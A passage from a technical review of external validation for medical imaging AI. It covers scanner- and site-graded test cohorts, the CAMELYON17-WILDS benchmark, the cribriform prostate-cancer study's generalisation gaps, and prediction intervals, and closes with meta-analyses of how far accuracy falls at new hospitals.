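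| What is new about the scanner | Source of the slides | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine; training data included the same model | Aichi, Aarhus, Karolinska University Hospital, Synlab laboratories in Switzerland, Finland and France | 3,807 |
| The model; training data included the same manufacturer | Mehiläinen in Finland, Uppsala, Cologne, Wiener Neustadt | 4,634 |
| The manufacturer | Lodz in Poland, 78 slides from Aquesta | 2,023 |

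Scanners of the same model share their optics, colour processing and file format, so more than a third of the fully external images test less scanner variation than the label suggests. They still test some, because two machines of the same model can differ. In the study by Bender and colleagues, two such photoacoustic machines differed enough to cause errors in an AI disease model. Only about a fifth of the images come from a manufacturer new to the AI model, Grundium.

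The entry for Uppsala is hard to check because it gives no serial number and combines the model name S360 with the type number C13210, which also belongs to two machines at Uppsala University that scanned development slides. The protocol treats the scanner as new, and it may well be. If it was one of those two machines, 2,570 images would move from the fully external to the partly external grade.

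### The thin middle grade

The 58 Aquesta slides are the only cohort that the protocol labels partly external. If a model classified 52 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 79% to 95%, so only a large drop from the internal score would be detectable.

These slides are also unusual. The team selected them for tissue types that pathologists find difficult, such as adenosis, a benign crowding of small glands that can resemble cancer. Thirteen come from operations that remove prostate tissue through the urethra and one from a removed prostate, although the system is meant for needle biopsies. A low score might therefore be due to the choice of slides rather than the laboratory.

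Comparing these 58 Aquesta slides with the other 78, which the team scanned on the Grundium machine, does not isolate the scanner's effect, because the two sets contain different slides with a different mix of tissue. Adenosis appears on 18 of the 58 slides and 7 of the 78, while simple atrophy appears on 1 of the 58 and 15 of the 78.

The team could have built a better partly external cohort, almost nine times as large as the one it used, from 503 Lodz slides it had scanned on the Philips machine that also scanned training slides. It kept those images out of the main test so that Lodz would remain fully external, and reserved them for comparing scanners.

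### Time, place and type of patient

Researchers who study clinical prediction models usually grade tests by when and where they take place and which patients they include. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of external test. A temporal test uses later patients from the original hospital, a geographical test uses another institution, and a domain test uses a different clinical context, such as children instead of adults. One of its examples is a model that predicts readmission or death within a week of leaving intensive care. The model's developers trained it on Amsterdam patients treated between 2004 and March 2016 and tested it on patients treated there up to 2019. A later study tested it in Leiden.

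The right test depends on who will use the model. A hospital that built a model for its own patients needs temporal evidence, while a hospital adopting a model built elsewhere needs geographical evidence, ideally from its own site. If a model does poorly at new sites, de Hond and colleagues suggest updating it separately for each one, since it may not be possible to build a single model that works everywhere.

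"Internal" has a narrower meaning in this scheme, covering only data from exactly the same underlying population as the development data, which researchers usually obtain by cross-validation or repeated resampling. De Hond and colleagues would therefore call a cohort from the same laboratory and scanner two years later external, while Mulliqi and colleagues would call it internal. The distinction matters because a model can score lower on other data from its own institution, as the COVID-19 model of Shenouda and colleagues did on a collection that covered a longer period.

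Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, say that a test is stronger the more its patients differ from those in the original study. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes temporal validation as a weak form of validation. That ranking makes sense for patients but is less reliable for images. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a temporal test there could change the images more than a geographical test that uses the old scanner for another hospital's slides. A study therefore needs to report the scanner separately from the time and place.

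Such reporting seems uncommon. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* classified 56 cancer studies. Of these, 29 tested a model on patients from both another time and another place, nine only on patients from another place, and 12 only on later patients at a single institution. The breakdown mentions scanners for two of the 56, though not every model in such a review uses images.

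Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, extend the Karolinska design to older material. They plan to run the frozen model on biopsies from Swedish men diagnosed between 1998 and 2015, using laboratories new to the model. Differences between decades could come from ageing slides, older preparation methods or the patients, but should not come from equipment, because the team digitised all the slides on the same scanning platform. Grading rules also changed during the period, when a 2005 revision dropped Gleason patterns 1 and 2. To limit differences between readers, the main reference standard is one pathologist's annotations, which cover most of the slides. The study samples patients by outcome, and half of them died of cancer, so a comparison with an ordinary clinical cohort would mix the effects of slide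 age and disease severity.

The two protocols differ on which data were used to develop the model. Ji and colleagues list S:t Göran, Stavanger and Stockholm3 as development sources and place Radboud only among the tuning data. They therefore describe their 3DHISTECH scanner as new to a model trained on Aperio, Hamamatsu and Philips images. Mulliqi and colleagues assign most of Radboud's patients to development, and a 3DHISTECH machine scanned those patients' slides. The cohort is fully external in either case, but if the earlier protocol, by Mulliqi and colleagues, is right, the scanner manufacturer is not new to the model.

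### Starting from the images a product will meet

Homeyer and colleagues ask whether the test data represent every image a product may encounter in its intended use, which they call the target population of images, but they do not rank cohorts. They recommend that developers define this population before collecting any test data. Developers should then take every case from a set period, such as a year, in several laboratories in different countries, and keep any artefacts and unusual tissue the product would have to handle. Synthetic images cannot substitute for real ones, because the methods that generate them simplify the variation the test is supposed to measure.

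They also recommend scoring important subsets separately, including each type of scanner, because accuracy in a small subset can be more than 20% worse without showing in the average. A single "external" score for the eleven Karolinska cohorts could hide such a gap, since nearly half of the images come from two sources, Uppsala and the Synlab laboratory in Switzerland.

For a test set to be independent, Homeyer and colleagues require its images to come from different patients than the development images, and say they should also come from different clinical sites. They cite a study of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection from many hospitals, in which accuracy was often overestimated when one site supplied both development and test data. Common methods of standardising or varying the colours did not prevent models from learning which site a slide came from. The recommendations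 list scanners as a source of variety that test data should cover, but the independence rule does not mention them. The 58 Aquesta slides would therefore meet that rule even though their scanner had also digitised training slides.

The Karolinska protocol meets many of these recommendations, especially on separate sites and laboratories in several countries, but does less well on sampling and secrecy. The slides from Aichi, Aquesta and Uppsala and the 146 from Karolinska University Hospital are convenience samples, which the team or the sites chose because they were available or of special interest. The Uppsala, Cologne and Wiener Neustadt data are public, whereas Homeyer and colleagues would ideally keep test data unpublished and have an independent body run the evaluation. The design freeze stops the team from adjusting the model to its test results, but it does not prove to outsiders that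 nobody looked at the public data beforehand.

There is no agreed number of laboratories and scanners that is enough, so this remains a matter of judgement. Homeyer and colleagues report that test sets in studies at the time typically covered fewer than five sites and fewer than five scanner types, and they call for experiments on how such coverage affects the quality of an evaluation. The Karolinska protocol is much broader.

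### A held-out hospital as a public benchmark

Machine-learning researchers have had a shared test of this kind since 2020, when *WILDS* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced CAMELYON17-WILDS. It uses 50 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 small patches. A model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the tuning data, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

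A standard neural network averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital, which was used for tuning, and 70.3% at the fifth. When the team retrained the network from ten random starting points, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Accuracy at the training and tuning hospitals did not reliably predict which versions would do well at the fifth.

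The 93.2% was measured on patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so it does not count as a matched test. The model had already seen tissue from the same patients with the same stain, and patches can overlap at their edges. The 84.9% is a tuning score, because the team used the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training.

Koh and colleagues tested whether a new hospital is unfamiliar to the model or just harder, a question that a graded set of cohorts leaves open. They moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half of the gap. The test slides stayed the same, so that part of the loss came from unfamiliarity. In the Karolinska design, an outside cohort could be difficult for any model, wherever its training data came from, and readers could not tell this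 from the grade alone.

WILDS gives little information about scanners and identifies hospitals only by number. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) reports that one 3DHISTECH scanner at Radboud digitised the original slides from Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital and Rijnstate Hospital. Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner, and the LabPON laboratory used a Philips one. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) states that centres 0, 3 and 4 shared a scanner. These are the three training hospitals. If so, the training data vary in staining but not in scanner, and the other two hospitals differ from the training hospitals in both laboratory and scanner. A model trained on these data would have no examples to teach it to ignore scanner differences.

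The same slides can provide every grade if researchers divide them differently. *nnMIL* (2025) describes a model trained on CAMELYON16, an earlier collection from Radboud and Utrecht, and uses CAMELYON17 slides from all five hospitals for "external evaluation". The scanner details from Litjens and colleagues suggest a different classification:

| Hospital | Laboratory in training data | Scanner in training data | Grade |
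|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud, Utrecht | Yes | Yes | Matched |
| Canisius-Wilhelmina, Rijnstate | No | Yes, Radboud's | Partly external |
| LabPON | No | No | Fully external |

Even the matched grade assumes that the two collections have no real patients in common. Outsiders cannot confirm this because CAMELYON17's organisers grouped slides into artificial patients.

### Later versions of the benchmark

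Researchers were still using the WILDS hospitals in 2026, often with a different design. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) kept the original patches but chose its model using only the training hospitals. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, also replaced the internal patches with ones from three patients who had supplied no training or tuning data. The table compares the standard networks in each study:

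| Study | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 93.2% (same slides) | 84.9% (used for tuning) | 70.3% |
| *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* | 96.6% (same slides) | 78.7% | 67.3% |
| Siddique and colleagues | 91.0% (new patients) | 58.9% | 67.6% |

Models do much better on the fourth hospital's data when that data was used to choose the model. Differences in the networks and their training probably contributed too, so the table does not isolate the effect of tuning. The ranking of the two outside hospitals reverses in the last row, so neither is harder for every model.

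Using separate patients for the internal test is an improvement, but three is a very small number. Tumour patches also made up 24% of the internal test and 50% of each external one, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. Sensitivity does not depend on that mix, and it fell from 65.9% to 25.3% at the fourth hospital and 44.5% at the fifth. Siddique and colleagues' proposed architecture lost much less accuracy, scoring 93.4% on the internal test, 84.5% at the fourth hospital and 86.8% at the fifth. They tried four versions of it and only one of each competitor, although they chose between the versions using only the training hospitals.

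Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trains on each of five hospitals in turn and tests on the other four, which gives 20 transfers. Koyun reports the same-hospital scores only as an upper bound because patches from one slide can be on both sides of the split. Keeping each slide on one side would have made the share of tumour patches range from 0.1% to 83% across the parts of the split, and the probability calibration results would have reflected those differences. According to the scanner list in Litjens and colleagues, six of the 20 transfers keep the same scanner and 14 change it. Comparing the two groups would provide the middle grade that the Karolinska protocol barely covers, although each transfer would still involve different patients.

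Ahmed and Namira (2026), in *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, use 492 whole slides with corrected labels. They leave out each of the five hospitals in turn, so every slide is tested once as a slide from an unseen hospital. De Hond and colleagues describe this leave-one-site-out design as a form of geographical validation. Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate share a scanner, so when one of them is left out, the training data still include slides from that scanner. Those three rounds are therefore partly external, and the other two are fully external. For a final check, Ahmed and Namira use 858 further slides that were not used in development. They do not call this external validation, because the slides come from the same group of hospitals.

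Other extensions examine a model's internal representation instead of holding out a hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses PathoROB, which tests whether that representation groups images more by their biology than by the centre they came from. PathoROB covers 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres and includes CAMELYON slides. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) matches samples by biology across centres and adds a set of prostate biopsies. These measures can detect sensitivity to the centre before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but they do not show how many diagnoses would be wrong at a new hospital.

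## How is robustness calculated from graded cohorts?

Researchers can measure robustness by comparing scores across graded test cohorts. The simplest measure is the generalisation gap, the score on the matched test minus the score on an external cohort. The cribriform cancer study by Szolnoky and colleagues, which follows the Karolinska protocol, gives enough detail to show how the calculation works and where it can mislead.

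### The cribriform results

The team trained its model on 640 slides from 430 patients in the Stockholm3, S:t Göran and Stavanger cohorts. The team then froze the model and tested it once on 261 internal slides from 171 patients and 266 external slides from 104 patients. The external slides came from three new laboratories and new scanners. Every slide was meant to contain Gleason pattern 4 or 5, because cribriform growth occurs only in high-grade cancer. The model therefore had to tell cribriform cancer from other high-grade cancer, which is a finer distinction than telling cancer from benign tissue.

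The team had already trained the model with standard methods for handling unfamiliar images. They randomly changed the colour, sharpness and noise of the images, and where a slide had several scans, they picked one at random in each training round.

| Cohort | Slides (cribriform) | AUC | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm3 | 211 (43) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
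| Stavanger | 50 (19) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| All internal | 261 (62) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Aichi, Japan | 73 (28) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Lodz, Poland | 137 (55) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Synlab, Switzerland | 56 (11) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| All external | 266 (94) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

### The gap and its interval

The AUC gap is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. Both scores are uncertain, so the gap is too. The internal and external cohorts have no patients in common, so their sampling errors are independent, and the half-widths of the two published 95% intervals combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

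$$(s_{\text{int}} - s_{\text{ext}}) \pm \sqrt{h_{\text{int}}^2 + h_{\text{ext}}^2}$$

The internal AUC has an interval of 0.95 to 0.99, a half-width of 0.02. The external one runs from 0.86 to 0.93, a half-width of 0.035. The combined half-width is 0.04, so the gap is 0.07 with an approximate interval of 0.03 to 0.11. The same method gives the other gaps:

| Measure | Internal | External | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
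|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.30 |

Specificity was lower in the external cohorts, where the model wrongly flagged 30 of every 100 slides without cribriform growth, compared with 7 of every 100 in the matched test.

These intervals could be too narrow if the team calculated them by resampling slides rather than patients. Slides from one patient resemble each other, and the 56 Swiss slides came from only 12 patients, so resampling slides would treat them as more independent than they are. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from having tested at these three external hospitals rather than others.

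### What the AUC leaves out

A 0.07 drop in AUC sounds mild next to a fourfold rise in false alarms, partly because of the scale AUC uses. With an AUC of 0.97, the model ranks 3 in 100 pairs of cribriform and negative slides in the wrong order. With an AUC of 0.90, it misorders 10 in 100. If the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width and the threshold is set to catch 90% of cribriform slides, an AUC of 0.97 implies about 8 false alarms per 100 negative slides, and an AUC of 0.90 implies about 30. The overall external result is therefore roughly what an AUC of 0.90 should produce.

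AUC also ignores where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Applying the normal-curve calculation to each hospital shows how much that matters here:

| Hospital | AUC | False alarms per 100 implied at 90% sensitivity | Actual false alarms per 100 | Actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichi | 0.92 | 24 | 51 | 100% |
| Lodz | 0.89 | 33 | 33 | 89% |
| Synlab | 0.95 | 15 | 4 | 73% |

At Lodz, the false alarms are consistent with the lower AUC. The model ranked those slides less well, so a higher threshold would only trade false alarms for missed cases. At Aichi, the threshold was too low for the local scores. At Synlab it may have been too high, though the evidence is only three missed slides out of 11. Szolnoky and colleagues write that sensitivity stayed high "across cohorts (0.90–0.92)", but those figures are the two pooled totals, one of which masks the lower sensitivity at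 Synlab.

The team also published calibration plots, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The two matched closely on internal slides. On external slides, the model diagnosed cribriform growth too often, and its predicted probabilities diverged from the observed frequencies, especially at intermediate probabilities. Errors in that range matter most because a small shift can move a slide across the 0.5 threshold.

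The model's last step converts raw scores into probabilities. The team fitted this step to held-out slides from the training hospitals, which partly explains the good internal match.

A calibration plot can be summarised by the ratio of observed to expected cases, where the expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports this ratio for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women from a later study, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. Its probabilities were too low, while the cribriform model's were too high. The AUC does not show either error.

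### Three explanations for the false alarms

Szolnoky and colleagues attribute the drop to the choice of slides, the fixed threshold and differences between pathologists. Readers can check these explanations against the details of each cohort.

At some hospitals, a local pathologist first marked slides as cribriform or not, and the team deliberately included many of those marked cribriform. An expert then made the final decision. When the expert overruled a positive first reading, the slide became an unusually hard negative, because a pathologist had already read it as cribriform. According to the supplement to the preprint by Szolnoky and colleagues, the Lodz sample had 74 slides with a positive first reading, but only 55 slides were positive in the end. At least 19 of its 82 negatives were therefore hard cases of this kind, which fits the poorer ranking there.

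This explanation does not fit Aichi, which had the most false alarms, because one pathologist read all 73 slides there, with no second round of selection. Stavanger also fits it poorly. Of 200 slides there, 120 had a positive first reading and 66 were finally positive, so at least 54 of the 134 negatives (40%) were hard cases, a larger share than the minimum at Lodz. Specificity in the Stavanger test was still 0.84, although this was calculated from only 31 negative slides. The model had also trained on other Stavanger slides selected in the same way, which may have helped.

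The fixed threshold is consistent with the opposite errors at Aichi and Synlab. Under the decision rule that Van Calster, Collins and colleagues describe, using a threshold of 0.5 means treating a false alarm and a missed case as equally harmful. Szolnoky and colleagues argue that a false alarm does less harm here, because the model is meant to pick out slides for a pathologist to review. Their argument supports a lower threshold, which would produce even more false alarms.

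The last explanation is that experts disagree about what counts as cribriform, with an average kappa of 0.56 in earlier work. A different expert set the reference standard for each external cohort. The expert for Lodz was the lead pathologist, who had also labelled the training slides, so a change of reader cannot explain the fall there. At Aichi the reader was new, but all the other conditions had changed too, so the study cannot isolate the reader's effect.

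Some of the false alarms were borderline slides, which the team counted as negative. Among external slides whose borderline status was recorded, experts had called 38% of the false alarms borderline, compared with 14% of the correct negatives. But excluding borderline slides from the Lodz results raises specificity only from 0.67 to 0.73. The Aichi slides have no borderline labels.

The authors also suggest that differences in the prevalence of cribriform growth contributed to the lower kappa and poor calibration. In the pooled results, these differences should have had the opposite effect. Cribriform slides were more common in the external set, which alone would have raised kappa from 0.81 to 0.84 if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their internal values. It would also have made the predicted probabilities too low, because about 64% of slides scored at 0.50 would have been cribriform.

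### The rescans and the nine pathologists

Szolnoky and colleagues rescanned 71 Stockholm slides, 19 of them cribriform, on scanners from four manufacturers. They report kappas from 0.90 to 0.97 between the model's answers on each pair of scanners. With so few slides, that corresponds to about one to three changed answers per pair.

One of the four scanners, a Grundium, had supplied no training images. Serial numbers in the protocol by Mulliqi and colleagues show that it also digitised the Lodz slides. On Stockholm slides, the model's answers on this scanner's images agreed closely with its answers on images from the other three (kappas of 0.93 to 0.97), but specificity on the Lodz slides was 0.67. The scanner is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in specificity at Lodz, unless it lowers specificity only in combination with that laboratory's staining.

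The other result is the basis for the "pathologist-level" claim in the study's title. Nine expert pathologists and the model classified 88 Stockholm slides, and the team calculated each rater's average kappa with the pathologists. The model had the highest average, 0.66, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. The lead pathologist, whose labels had trained the model, ranked third of the ten with 0.61.

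Szolnoky and colleagues acknowledge that both analyses used only internal slides and may overestimate performance. Only the Stockholm cohort had slides with several scans and several readers. The study therefore shows that, on slides from a laboratory included in its training data, the model agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It contains no such comparison for Aichi, Lodz or Synlab. The external kappa of 0.55 cannot replace one because it measures agreement with a single reader on different slides.

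### Mean gap

With several external cohorts, researchers need a way to combine them. If *s*₀ is the matched score and *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores at *k* external hospitals, the mean gap is

$$\bar g = s_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i$$

Averaging the gaps across hospitals gives every hospital equal weight. Pooling all the slides gives more weight to large cohorts, and Lodz supplied just over half of the external slides here. The mean AUC gap is 0.05, and the pooled gap is 0.07. For sensitivity, the mean gap is 0.05 and the pooled gap is 0.02. Researchers should report which method they used.

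Pooling also changes what an AUC measures. In the pooled external set, about 61% of the pairs of cribriform and non-cribriform slides come from two different hospitals, and doctors never have to rank a Polish biopsy against a Japanese one. The effect was small here, since the AUC for pairs from the same hospital also averages about 0.90, but it was large in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

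A mean can also hide errors in opposite directions, as with the thresholds at Aichi and Synlab. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025), a simulation study, defines degradation as the absolute difference between internal and external AUC. Taken literally, that definition would count an improvement at an external hospital as degradation.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model is good, either. A model with an AUC of 0.70 everywhere has no gap, so choosing the model with the smallest gap could mean choosing one that is worse at every hospital. In the same simulations, complex models had higher internal AUCs than a simple linear one, but their AUCs fell more at new sites as the relationship between patient features and disease varied more from site to site.

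Finally, the gap can reflect differences between patients as much as a failure of the model. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) leaves out one hospital at a time and compares the usual external score with a score on only patients who resemble the development patients. The usual method showed a gap at four of the hospitals, but the matched comparison gave more mixed results.

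### Worst cohort

A hospital deciding whether to trust a model may care less about its average performance than about how badly it could perform. The worst-cohort score is the lowest of the external scores, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ). In the cribriform study, the worst cohort depends on the measure. The lowest AUC is 0.89 (Lodz), the lowest specificity is 0.49 (Aichi) and the lowest sensitivity is 0.73 (Synlab).

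The lowest of several noisy scores is also probably low partly by chance. Suppose a model has a true specificity of 0.90 at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 45 negative slides. Each score then has a standard error of 0.045 from sampling alone, and the lowest of the ten will average about 0.83. With 30 such hospitals, the lowest will average about 0.81. A study that includes more hospitals will therefore tend to report a lower minimum score, even if the model is equally good at all of them.

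Sampling variation alone is unlikely to explain the specificity of 0.49 at Aichi. If the true specificity there were 0.70, the overall external figure, fewer than 1 in 100 samples of 45 slides would give 0.49 or lower. The Swiss sensitivity of 0.73 is much weaker evidence of a real difference, because its interval runs from 0.43 to 1.00.

### Spread between hospitals

The standard deviation of the external scores measures how much accuracy varies from place to place. *Saga* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a cancer patient's disease will develop. It reports that the model's AUC for progression within a year was 0.849 ± 0.021 when each medical centre was left out in turn. The 0.021 is the standard deviation between centres, not a margin of error on the mean, which would get smaller as the number of centres grew.

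Sampling noise inflates this measure too. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and the same mathematics applies to hospitals. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so the correction is to subtract the latter:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2$$

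Here *s̄* is the mean external score, *σ*ᵢ is the standard error at hospital *i*, and *τ* is the estimated true spread. For the three external hospitals, the correction makes a large difference to one measure and almost none to the other:

| Measure | Observed standard deviation | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Specificity | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The differences in AUC between Aichi, Lodz and Synlab are about as large as chance would produce, but chance explains very little of the differences in specificity. A study that reported only the spread in AUC would make the model look consistent across hospitals, even though its false alarms ranged from 4 to 51 per 100 negative slides.

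Bootstrapping the spread to get an interval adds the noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. In their example with income data, differences between groups were significant under the ordinary measures but not under the corrected one. But no correction can make up for too few hospitals. With three hospitals, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to about six times it.

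### A prediction interval for the next hospital

A confidence interval for the mean describes average accuracy across hospitals like those tested. A hospital considering the model needs to know what might happen at one new site, and a prediction interval answers that question. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give the standard formula:

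$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \hat\sigma_\mu^2}$$

The estimated mean is *μ̂*, its standard error is *σ̂*_μ, and *τ̂* is again the spread between hospitals. Testing more hospitals reduces the standard error towards zero but doesn't change the true spread, so the interval never shrinks to a point. The multiplier *t* allows for the uncertainty in *τ̂* and falls sharply as hospitals are added, from 12.7 for three hospitals to 3.2 for five and 2.3 for ten.

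Scores such as AUC cannot exceed 1, and their distribution across hospitals is often skewed. Snell and colleagues simulated 1,000 validation studies of 500,000 patients each and found that the distribution was much closer to normal after converting each AUC to its logit, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). They recommend calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting its endpoints back to AUC.

When *τ* is estimated with the common DerSimonian–Laird method, the formula gives a mean specificity of 0.74 for the cribriform study and a prediction interval that covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For AUC, the estimate of *τ* is zero, but the interval still runs from 0.35 to 0.99. Three hospitals are enough to show that specificity can fall sharply, but far too few to predict the result at another hospital. If eleven hospitals of similar size varied as much as these three, the interval for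 specificity would still run from about 0.23 to 0.96, but its width would then come mostly from real differences between hospitals.

Even with a large cohort, it can remain uncertain whether a model will outperform existing tools at a new hospital. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts death from sepsis, using 23,333 patients in three US health systems, one of which had supplied the training data. The model did better than the existing tools in all three, but some of the prediction intervals for its advantage at a new hospital included zero.

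With more sites, the intervals become informative. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* pooled results from many groups of patients on the logit scale. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses one of the models from that study as an example. Across 24 cohorts in 16 countries, the model had an average AUC of 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so the death rate at a new hospital might be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted rate to nearly twice the predicted rate. As with the cribriform model, the predicted probabilities transferred less well than the ranking of patients.

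A prediction interval is valid only for a new hospital that resembles the ones already tested. Most cohorts in retrospective studies come from institutions that had slides and staff available for research, and the formula does not correct for this selection. An interval calculated from university hospitals could be much too narrow for a small private laboratory with an older scanner.

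## How large is the fall in published studies?

The cribriform study tested one model at three outside hospitals, too few to show how far accuracy usually falls. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external scores of 86 algorithms from 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. Of these algorithms, 70 (81%) scored lower on external data.

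Yu and colleagues called a fall "modest" if it was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "substantial" if it was at least 0.10. By that standard, 42 algorithms (49%) had at least a modest fall, and 21 of those had a substantial one. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the whole distribution in percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Change on external data | Algorithms |
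|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Sampling noise must have moved many of these scores, because the external datasets were much smaller than the development datasets. But noise alone would raise about as many scores as it lowered, and 42 fell by at least 0.05 while only four rose by that much. Since almost exactly half of the algorithms fell by 0.05 or more, the median fall was probably just under 0.05.

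The same fall in AUC can matter more for one model than for another. Drops from 0.98 to 0.93 and from 0.75 to 0.70 both count as modest, but the first more than triples the share of wrongly ordered pairs, while the second raises it by only a fifth.

Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger fall and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes them as saying that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions in it had a statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence against training on data from more hospitals, because the algorithms dealt with different organs, diseases and types of scan, and that variety could easily hide a moderate benefit.

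### Reviews since 2022

The closest successor, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller, with six CT and MRI studies selected from a search covering 2022 to mid-2025. It reports a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. The largest fall in specificity was 24 percentage points, from 94% to 70%, for a model that detects neck fractures and was tested externally on older patients.

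The median fall comes from only four pairs of AUCs, and one pair is wrong. Suleman and colleagues list a prostate MRI system with an internal AUC of 0.95 and an external AUC of 0.91. In the original paper, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 0.91 is the system's score and 0.95 is the radiologists' score in the same validation study. Without that pair, the median fall is about 0.02.

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) gives a far larger median fall of 0.09 across 100 imaging studies. However, its literature search returned exactly 100 records and all qualified, which is so unusual that the figure deserves little weight.

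Meta-analyses of single tasks are more informative. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of algorithms approved in the United States for finding blood clots in the lungs. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) combined 44 studies. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 39 studies on distinguishing glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that has spread there. The table also includes an older result from *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*.

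| Task | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast and cervical cancer (2022) | 89% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Blood clots in the lungs, CT (2025) | 91% | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Fractures, CT (2026) | 94% | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, MRI (2026) | 89% | 84% | 83% | 81% |

Sensitivity is 2 to 9 points lower on external data in every row, while specificity is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. For fractures, this means 15 missed per 100 fractures instead of 6. In the cribriform study, almost all of the loss was in specificity, so there is no general rule about which kind of error will increase.

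The fracture result also shows that a pooled gap can be a poor measure of how far any one model's accuracy falls. Husarek and colleagues counted every test of a commercial product as external, and those products had pooled sensitivities of only 68% to 80%. Their external group therefore differs from the internal group in software as well as in hospitals.

Some tasks show no clear gap. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* covers models that detect age-related macular degeneration, a cause of sight loss, in photographs of the retina. Nine studies with external validation had a pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 94%, compared with 90% and 91% in five studies without it. Fourteen studies may be too few to detect a difference of several points in either direction.

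### Chest X-rays with fixed thresholds

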